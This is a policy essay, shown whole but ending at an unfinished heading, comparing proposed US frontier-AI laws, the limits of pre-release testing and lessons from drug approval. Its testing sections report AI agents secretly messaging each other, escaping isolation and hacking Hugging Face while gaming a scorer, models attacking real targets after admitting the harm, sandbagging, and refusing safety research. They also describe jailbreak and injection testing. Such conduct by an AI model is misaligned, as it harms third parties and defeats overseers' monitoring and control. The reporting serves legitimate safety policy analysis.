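On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four co-sponsors from both parties. It would require developers to write safety frameworks, publish a report with each new model and report incidents, and it would license private verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* says the Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a developer's work. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* states that the bill is meant to provide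 federal oversight of both development and deployment, so the government could act against a model before any customer had used it.

The bill narrowed preemption to new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. States would mostly keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a favourable analysis. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* welcomed the bill but noted that it lacked protection for whistleblowers. Officials could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, so if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover them. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

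Preemption of state law remained the main dispute in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block models, and override state AI laws. Two days later, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, sent Senate leaders a list of minimum demands. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent auditors to examine models before any internal or external deployment, and states to keep the right to set stricter rules.

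### Three bills at the end of 2026

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison for the newsletter Transformer, calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

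**The revised FRONTIER Act.** On 19 November, Trahan outlined a new version of the July bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that it makes the federal rules a minimum that states may exceed. The new version also adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train their own more powerful successors. Obernolte has not put his name to it, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

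This is the least prescriptive of the three proposals. It relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards, so it falls short of what the groups behind the September letter called their minimum. The objection that auditors depend on the firms they audit also applies most strongly to it. Without a federal standard, a verifier has to judge a developer largely by the developer's own safety framework. A lenient verifier could then approve a weak plan because the developer had followed it.

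Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. In September, his *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only a law could bind every developer. The bill goes further and would forbid the release of an advanced model without approval. Private verifiers would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

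The main objection is that a political appointee would hold the veto. The regulator would sit in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. The same department sent Anthropic the Fable 5 letter and runs the testing centre that PBS News described as reporting informally to the White House. Under licensing, an appointee could also block a model by not signing the application. Private testing offers some protection, since an official who refused a model with a clean report would have to explain why, but it offers less when the report is ambiguous.

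Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the **SAFE AI Act** in November and then a discussion draft. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, a description that fits the Hugging Face attack well.

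The draft is the only one of the three that directly addresses the speed of development. It would let officials require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or the resources it puts into developing them, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

They consider delay the act's biggest problem. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in March 2027, they would apply from September 2028. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 less than three months apart, and at that pace it would release about six more models during those 18 months. The government would need the time to write the standards and hire people who could apply them. If a law required approval from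 its first day, a regulator with no staff would have to block every model or approve them all unchecked.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | Draft SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models; the July bill drew the line at 10²⁶ operations | Advanced models | Frontier models |
| Who tests | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
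| Who decides on release | The developer, unless the government blocks the model | The government, which must approve | The developer, within government standards, unless the Commerce Secretary blocks the model |
| If the reviewer is silent | Release goes ahead | The model stays unreleased | Depends on whether the developer must wait for tests to finish |
| Appeal | Ordinary courts | Ordinary courts | Ordinary courts; the sponsors also promise "due process" |
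| Internal use | Probably, since the July bill's emergency orders reached development | The approval rule applies to release | Yes, with tests before internal deployment |
| Start | The July bill set 180-day deadlines for writing rules | Hashim and colleagues give no date | Emergency power almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

Hashim and colleagues don't say what happens under any of the proposals if the reviewer fails to respond, and they mention no special route of appeal. The entries on silence are therefore based on who has to act before a model can be released, and the entries on appeal are based on general American law. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually lets a company ask a federal court to overturn an agency's final decision as arbitrary, or to order a decision that the agency has unreasonably delayed. Export-control law largely excludes this kind of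 review, so even a bill with no appeal clause would probably give developers more protection than Anthropic had in June.

That protection would be slow. A lawsuit can take a year, while a frontier model may lose its lead over competitors within a few months, so a developer that won its case could be left with a licence for an outdated product. Adding a deadline to the MONITOR Act, after which silence counted as approval, would help a developer more than a right to sue. It would also turn the bill into a time-limited power to block, which carries a greater risk of false clearance.

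### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic has circulated its own bill. Politico obtained the confidential text in October, and the company confirmed it was genuine. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

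Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each laboratory and its models. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The bill would also override some state laws.

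People who fear a political veto have reason to like this draft, because an official couldn't use it to block a model over its opinions or its developer's quarrel with the Pentagon. But the threshold would be hard to apply to an uncertain danger. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The possible loss is 50 times the $1 billion threshold, but the expected loss is $500 million, half the threshold. A developer could also argue that a danger this unlikely is not "imminent".

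Safety advocates reacted angrily. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and that passing it could prevent stronger laws. Anthropic soon said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

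Dario Amodei proposed a more demanding plan in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes the outside checks and the blocking power that Sacks objected to, as well as evaluators inside the laboratories and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Without a wait on internal use, a company could train a much stronger model, keep it from the public and still use it the same day to develop its successor. Amodei's plan would first give people two or three months to study the model. If a new generation normally took 180 days to build and all work stopped during the wait, the cycle would lengthen to between 240 and 270 days. The real slowdown would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with older models. The plan's effect would depend heavily on who decided that a model was "much stronger",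 since a company could avoid the wait by advancing in small steps.

### One disputed model under each plan

A hypothetical model shows where these proposals differ. Suppose its developer wants to release it in a month. In tests, it breaks into a simulated water company's network in three of 20 attempts, while its predecessor succeeded in one. The difference could easily be luck. The testers believe a skilled gang could use the model to do $2 billion of damage. The developer thinks the figure is below $200 million, because an attacker would need expert help at several points. Nobody has evidence that an attack is being planned.

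If the government supervised only the developer, a supervisor would check whether the company had a sound procedure for disputed results and had followed it, but nobody in government would rule on the model itself. Release would probably go ahead, and the supervisor could penalise the company later after seeing several careless decisions.

The revised FRONTIER Act would probably lead to the same launch date, but with more outside scrutiny. A private verifier would examine how the company handled the risk, and the government could step in. But an official would have to choose to act on disputed evidence to stop the model. The verifier's wording would matter a great deal, and the verifier might hope to keep the contract.

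Under the MONITOR Act, the same evidence would probably delay the launch. The developer would need approval, and an official with two conflicting estimates could ask for more tests. Even an official who thought the developer was right might prefer to wait, for the reason the Friedmans gave about drugs. Nobody could show which attacks the delay had prevented.

Once fully in force, the draft SAFE AI Act would make the dispute happen earlier. Government evaluators would test the model before the company's own engineers deployed it, perhaps months before the planned launch, when a fix would be cheaper and no customer was waiting. The result would depend on how the standard treated a small and uncertain gain in hacking ability. In the first 18 months, however, officials would have only the emergency power. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*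 (2026), a release from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs describes this as authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Three successes in 20 simulated attacks would hardly meet that description, so the model would go on sale.

Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the government could not block the model if the developer estimated the damage at $200 million. An estimate of $2 billion would meet the financial threshold, but officials would still have to show that the risk was imminent, and they would probably fail without a known plot. Amodei's November plan would require outside tests of the model, but its waiting period would not apply because the model is barely better than its predecessor.

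State law could change any of these results. In November a report commissioned by California's governor recommended that the state be able to issue emergency shutdown orders and cap recursive self-improvement. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January, according to Hashim and colleagues. None of the three federal proposals overrides stronger state laws, so a model could meet federal requirements and still be subject to a state order. Developers would then have to satisfy two authorities, but the public would have some protection if federal officials were negligent or biased.

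Suppose an outside researcher finds a jailbreak three days after the model goes on sale, as happened with Fable 5. Under the FRONTIER and SAFE proposals, the government could order a halt if it judged the danger serious enough. Under the MONITOR Act, it would have to reconsider an approval it had just given. In each case, officials could still send an export-control letter instead. Anthropic's draft is the clearest attempt to limit when the government may block a model, and its critics object to it for that reason.

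## What tests before release can and cannot find

A government check can protect people only from dangers that its tests detect. Government testers have already found dangerous abilities in frontier models, which supports the case for a check. But a model that passes may still be dangerous. In 2026, several models also did damage while their developers were still testing them, so blocking their release would not have prevented it.

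### How a government evaluation runs

Testers first need a working copy of the model. CAISI reaches closed models through cloud services and downloads open-weight models to its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its tests of a leading Chinese open-weight model. CAISI checked its own set-up for mistakes by reproducing two test scores that the developer had published.

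The testers then give the model tasks, such as a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is harder, because the model has to chain many such steps across a simulated network. To study autonomy, testers give the model a role with some freedom, such as a research assistant in an AI company, and watch whether it does what it was asked. Biological ability is harder to test, because testers can't let a model make a pathogen. CAISI's biology test counts how often a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but doesn't check whether the answers are right. It therefore measures the model's caution better than its usefulness to an attacker.

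Testers also try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They switch off the developer's filters, give the model tools and let it work for a long time. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that on some tasks better elicitation changed the results much more than switching to a newer version of the model did.

To test the safeguards, CAISI switches the filters back on and tries known jailbreaks. It also hides hostile instructions in emails and documents to see whether they can hijack an agent. CAISI's report compares GLM-5.2 with other models but sets no pass mark. A regulator with a veto would need one to judge the results, so it would have to decide how much hacking ability is too much.

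### Three published evaluations

In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results for Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had declined to release generally. The model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also describes a test in which models try to take over a simulated company network. This requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model averaged 16.

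AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. It couldn't say whether the model would beat a well-defended network, because the test range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Anthropic had limited access to the model to about 50 companies, and The Decoder thought the results at least partly supported that decision. AISI didn't mention any change to the model itself.

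The second evaluation looked at behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research. They gave it research tasks inside a simulated AI company, with opportunities to do the work badly on purpose. An AI grader flagged some transcripts, but every flagged case the researchers reviewed was a false alarm. The model often refused to help, however, for example when the research would reduce models' autonomy. Souly and colleagues called the results initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage, but warned that they might miss a model that sabotaged research only when confident of getting away with it.

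CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 three weeks after the developer had published the weights, too late to affect the release. On a test that asks models to build attacks from known flaws in browser software, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, against 57 for Mythos Preview and 41 for GPT-5.5. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of ten longer tasks that required it to develop an attack and did not mention a malicious purpose. CAISI judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI agreed on short tasks but found it closer to the older Opus 4.5 on long ones, so two competent laboratories can rank a model differently if they use different tasks.

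### Why failing a test proves little

If a model breaks into a computer system during a test, that is good evidence of a dangerous ability unless the model cheated. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a security exercise by looking up the answer online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. Results like these make a model look more capable than it is and could lead a government to wrongly block its release.

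A failure, by contrast, can be bad luck. A model that can break into a certain network in a quarter of its attempts will still fail ten times in a row about 6 per cent of the time, and a determined attacker can try more than ten times. Attackers can also let each attempt run longer. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that point.

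One of Mythos Preview's failures was soon out of date. In April it could not complete a second range, which focuses on industrial control systems. AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems, since the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way. A month later, a newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts and the company network in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

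Tests also become less useful as models improve. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a Stanford report as saying that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Once every leading model scores near the maximum, a test can't show which is more dangerous. Having fewer useful tests makes results less certain. When CAISI made a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, it had to estimate hacking ability from a single test of 41 tasks, which left a wider margin of error than for other models.

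### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models hundreds of transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time, and the weakest about 76 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. In each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best.

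Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured whether a model can recognise a test, not whether it does so unprompted or acts differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that the term "evaluation awareness" is used for several different things, and that a safety claim can mislead unless it specifies which one the researchers measured.

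Testers can make their tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and working patterns of a real coding assistant so closely that models could barely tell the simulation from real use on ordinary tasks. The models still flagged the sabotage scenarios as suspicious, because few people ask an assistant to do anything so sensitive. When it reasoned before answering, Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17 per cent of cases, about half the rate of the slightly older Sonnet 4.5.

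A falling rate is not necessarily reassuring, because a model can notice something without mentioning it. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, that kept the task the same but changed who the model thought was asking. Models tended to be slightly more cautious with employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did.

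When a model recognises that it is being tested, this distorts tests of behaviour more than tests of ability, because the model can behave honestly during the test but can't fake a successful hack. It could still fail a hacking test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) therefore argues that compulsory testing is necessary but not sufficient if a model can hide its abilities.

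### When a clearance goes out of date

Officials assess a particular version of a model with particular safeguards and tools, and all of these can change. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards despite long testing before its release. CAISI treats its jailbreak tests of open-weight models as only a minimum estimate of how easy they are to misuse, since users can remove the models' refusals.

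Updates complicate any approval regime because they can quickly make a model more capable. Mythos Preview's success rate on AISI's company network doubled between two versions a month apart. Reviewing every update could bring a regulator several applications a month from each developer, but if updates needed no review, a company could get a modest version cleared and then improve it. A sensible rule might require a quick retest after each update and a full review only if the scores rose sharply, though this would work only as long as the quick test could still detect improvement.

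### What a clearance tells the public

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the share of dangerous models that a review catches. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, and the reviewer wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the safe ones.

| | No review | Review catches 60% | Review catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models released | 100 | 40 | 10 |
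| Safe models released | 900 | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a released model is dangerous | 1 in 10 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 87 |
| Share of blocked models that are dangerous | – | 57% | 67% |

If a reviewer catches 90 per cent of dangerous models rather than 60 per cent, the number that reach the market falls by three-quarters. Clearance from a reviewer that catches 60 per cent still gives the public some evidence that a model is safe, but a hospital would be wrong to treat it as proof.

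The weaker reviewer is also more likely to do harm by creating false confidence, which is Lyons's objection to a government certificate. If customers relax their own precautions because a model has official clearance, each dangerous model that slips through will do more damage. If 40 dangerous models were released instead of 100, the benefit would disappear once the average damage from each rose to two and a half times its former level, whereas with ten released it would have to rise tenfold.

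If only one model in 100 is dangerous, the starting figure in the earlier break-even test, a cleared model has about a 1 in 240 chance of being dangerous under the weaker reviewer and 1 in 940 under the better one. But most of the models the better reviewer blocked would be safe. Out of 1,000 models, it would block 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 50 of the 990 safe ones.

Nobody knows the real detection rate, because nobody has a complete list of dangerous models to check the reviewers against. The rate probably varies by danger, and may be much higher for hacking, where success is visible, than for deception. A government that published separate findings for each danger would mislead people less than one that declared a model safe.

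### Harm during testing

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, in the company's worst incident, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first signs to May, when the company was training new research models. Agents that were supposed to work alone discovered they could leave one another messages in a shared software store, and later that they could reach the internet through it. A team at the company noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a security alert in early July didn't realise how significant it was. They rebuilt the store and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests.

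Within days the agents had set up a new message board. Roughly 1,200 of them used it and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, about a week after the break-in. The model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026).

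Anthropic disclosed four incidents that occurred during the kind of cybersecurity testing it does before release. Each time, Anthropic told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the model connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it identified the accounts as real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and took place in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

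Government testers made a similar mistake. In July AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, with their filters off and internet access deliberately left on. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

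Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the results don't show what they would do in the real world.

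AISI's researchers tried to separate the two explanations, recklessness and an honest belief that nothing was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the attack on the software project in a simulation without internet access. They stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code and edited its notes to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, the model usually said, if asked, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. But when they let it carry on with its task, it attacked in every run, even after 16 edits. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

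Five of the six other models in this comparison also often attacked after saying that attacking would cause real harm. A test that relies on asking a model what it would do can therefore be falsely reassuring. The exception, Opus 5.5, never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected it was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results.

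### Should assessment begin before internal use?

These incidents are the best argument for starting assessment before a company's own staff use a model, as the draft SAFE AI Act would do. Developers often test models without the filters that protect the public, and a failure during these tests can hurt outsiders. In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, Linch suspects that other serious incidents remain unknown and wants companies to report dangerous internal deployments.

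Outsiders currently see only what companies agree to show them. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand full transcripts. They judged that OpenAI had removed nothing important from their report except what the report noted. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information. METR also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected its decisions during drafting and editing. Investigators with a legal right of access wouldn't need a company to invite them.

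A test before internal use would still not have prevented the OpenAI incident unless someone had also contained the model properly. The first warning signs appeared during training, before such a test would normally take place. The attack happened during an evaluation of hacking ability, which a government tester would also run. The same kind of accident could happen in a government laboratory, as AISI's experience shows. An authority involved from the start of training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, could require secure test environments before a model became dangerous enough to need them.

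People who distrust the state have good reason to resist checks on how developers use models internally, because these would extend officials' say from products to research. An official who wanted to punish a company could hold up an experiment, and few outsiders would notice because no customer was waiting for it. Developers also produce many versions of a model during training, and requiring permission for each would involve the government in their daily work. Even inspectors with no veto could learn trade secrets.

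Placing inspectors inside companies can also make the inspectors less effective. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors most need access to staff, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But auditors who work beside staff every day may befriend them and hesitate to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards called such an arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

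A narrower rule could deal with much of the danger without requiring anyone to get permission to train a model or run an experiment. Developers would have to isolate powerful models during tests, monitor them in real time and report any escape quickly, and inspectors could check that they did. OpenAI and AISI both promised stronger isolation and closer monitoring after their incidents, so the rule would mostly make voluntary changes mandatory. It would not stop a company from internally using a model that officials considered too dangerous to run at all, so people who think such models are close will still want officials to have a veto over internal use.

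## What drug, aircraft and nuclear approval shows

Governments have decided for decades which drugs, airliners and reactors companies may sell or run, and both sides of the AI dispute cite the results. *Certified Safe* calls the approval of aircraft and drugs a great success, while opponents such as Londoño and the *Washington Examiner* treat the FDA as a warning. The evidence is best for drugs, because researchers can count how many reach the market and how many later prove dangerous.

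### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Before 1962 an American company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could start selling the drug. The power to object was enough to keep thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the US market. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to clear it because its maker hadn't tested it adequately.

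Thalidomide harmed some Americans anyway. *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, by the political scientist David Seidman, reports that 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. They gave the drug to about 20,000 patients and had no legal duty to say it was experimental. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken these tablets early in pregnancy.

Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to submit a plan before testing a drug on people, prove that the drug was effective as well as safe, and get the FDA's approval before selling it. Previously, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA didn't block it in time. The new law still gave the agency 180 days to decide, but the company had to wait for approval even if the agency missed that deadline.

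Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes two critics of the law, Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who argue that it would have done "little or nothing" to prevent the original tragedy. They are right about the requirement to prove effectiveness, which had nothing to do with birth defects. But the American victims got the drug through loosely supervised tests, and the law tightened the rules for those. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face also happened during testing, so rules on isolating and monitoring AI models under test would be a fairly close counterpart to this part of the law. The effectiveness requirement has no AI counterpart, because the AI proposals concern danger and leave customers to judge whether a model is useful. An AI regime could therefore avoid some of the cost of drug approval.

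### Peltzman's estimate of lost drugs

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how many the industry would have introduced without the law:

*n* = −2,990 + 471*X* + 46*P* − 0.67*N*

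Here *n* is the number of new drugs in a year. *X* is the logarithm of the number of prescriptions sold and *P* is the logarithm of spending on doctors, both averaged over the previous three years. *N* is the number of new drugs that companies had already introduced since 1945. A growing market encourages companies to develop drugs, while a large existing stock leaves less room for new ones.

The equation explains 80 per cent of the variation in new drugs before the amendments and predicts about 41 a year after them. The actual number was about 25 a year lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. He concluded that patients lost much more from missing drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. He estimated the net cost as equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases. Seidman gives Peltzman's dollar figures as roughly $100 million a year saved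 and $350 million to $450 million lost.

The FDA defended the law at Senate hearings in 1973. It pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962, but Peltzman's equation accounted for that. It also argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed fairly stable for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that "important" was a subjective label and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a significant change. Senators objected to his use of sales to measure a drug's value, because doctors often prescribe badly.

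The forecast also rests on only 15 yearly observations and assumes that nothing else important changed in 1962. Thalidomide might have made companies more cautious even without a new law. Britain is a partial check because it went through the same disaster. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61, but 48% fewer in 1966–71. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared individual drugs in the two countries and concluded that Britain had benefited from getting effective drugs sooner, with little additional harm from side effects.

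Seidman describes how such a lag could arise. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff blamed one colleague who could block applications and distrusted everything the companies told him. Managers then removed some of the bottlenecks, and by 1974 Wardell thought the agency had improved markedly.

Some critics of the FDA overstate what Peltzman's article found. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites it as finding no measurable improvement in safety, but the article explicitly leaves safety aside. Peltzman did address safety in a longer study and found no significant benefit, though Seidman calls that analysis "highly speculative". Measuring how often an AI regulator wrongly blocks models would be even harder, because companies produce too few frontier models a year for a reliable comparison of output before and after a law.

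### Fees in exchange for speed

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act to speed up FDA reviews. Companies pay fees that help the agency hire reviewers, and the agency aims to decide 90 per cent of applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for a priority drug and 12 months for a standard drug, later cut to ten. If the FDA misses it, the drug stays off the market, but the agency risks losing fee income.

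Drug approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues) attributes about two-thirds of the fall to the user-fee law. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) used data on sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate that faster approval was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to drug companies and consumers combined. It converted this gain into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

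They compare this with a loss of at most 56,000 life-years from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. They call that figure an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. But it omits harm from drugs that stayed on sale. The gains also depend on the assumption, which senators had attacked in 1973, that sales reflect a drug's real worth.

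The law provided money as well as deadlines. The FDA's drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. If Congress set a deadline for AI reviews without paying for more reviewers, it would have little reason to expect the same result.

### Approvals just before the deadline

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter suspected that deadlines made drug reviewers rush. In 2008 he, Zucker and Avorn reported that 14 per cent of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs. They counted a safety problem as serious if the maker withdrew the drug or if it received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

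The FDA said it couldn't reproduce these figures, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said the agency's records contained errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* puts his corrected figures at 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 per cent of the 226 others. Those are about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few coding mistakes can change the result a good deal. The two sides also disagreed about how many approvals came close to a deadline. An FDA official said the vast majority did, but in Carpenter's data 28 per cent did.

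*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a later study that used more drugs, found that a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in its fourth. By the eighth month the rate had dropped almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before Congress introduced deadlines. Among 337 drugs, those the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that haste does the most damage at the end of a review, when officials settle the warnings and the plan for managing risks.

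Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had disputed the first study, disputed this one too. *Time Enough for Safety*, which he wrote with Schick and Lanthier, corrected what they considered errors in the data and added other possible explanations. It found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied the time of year when regulators approved drugs, rather than legal deadlines. If approvals were spread evenly, about 8 per cent would fall in December. The actual share was 15 per cent in the United States and 21 per cent in a sample from Europe and Asia. Drugs approved during the December rush and similar rushes had significantly more reports of side effects, including deaths. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that these drugs were harder to review or that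 companies timed their applications to exploit the rush.

Hasty drug review causes an estimated 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. The estimate doesn't show whether the public is worse off overall, because an agency that is usually too cautious might do some good by hurrying. There is strong evidence that regulators bunch their decisions before deadlines, but the evidence that this harms patients is suggestive and disputed.

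Cohen and colleagues also complicate the Friedmans' claim that delay is always safer for officials. They suggest that reviewers in a hurry lean towards approval, because the public can count approvals immediately while side effects may take years to appear. In the 1970s, by contrast, the FDA's commissioner complained that Congress had never held a hearing on a failure to approve a drug. Officials seem to avoid whichever mistake gets them into trouble at the time. If the White House judged AI reviewers by how many models they cleared on time, they might become too lenient.

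### One standard of proof for every disease

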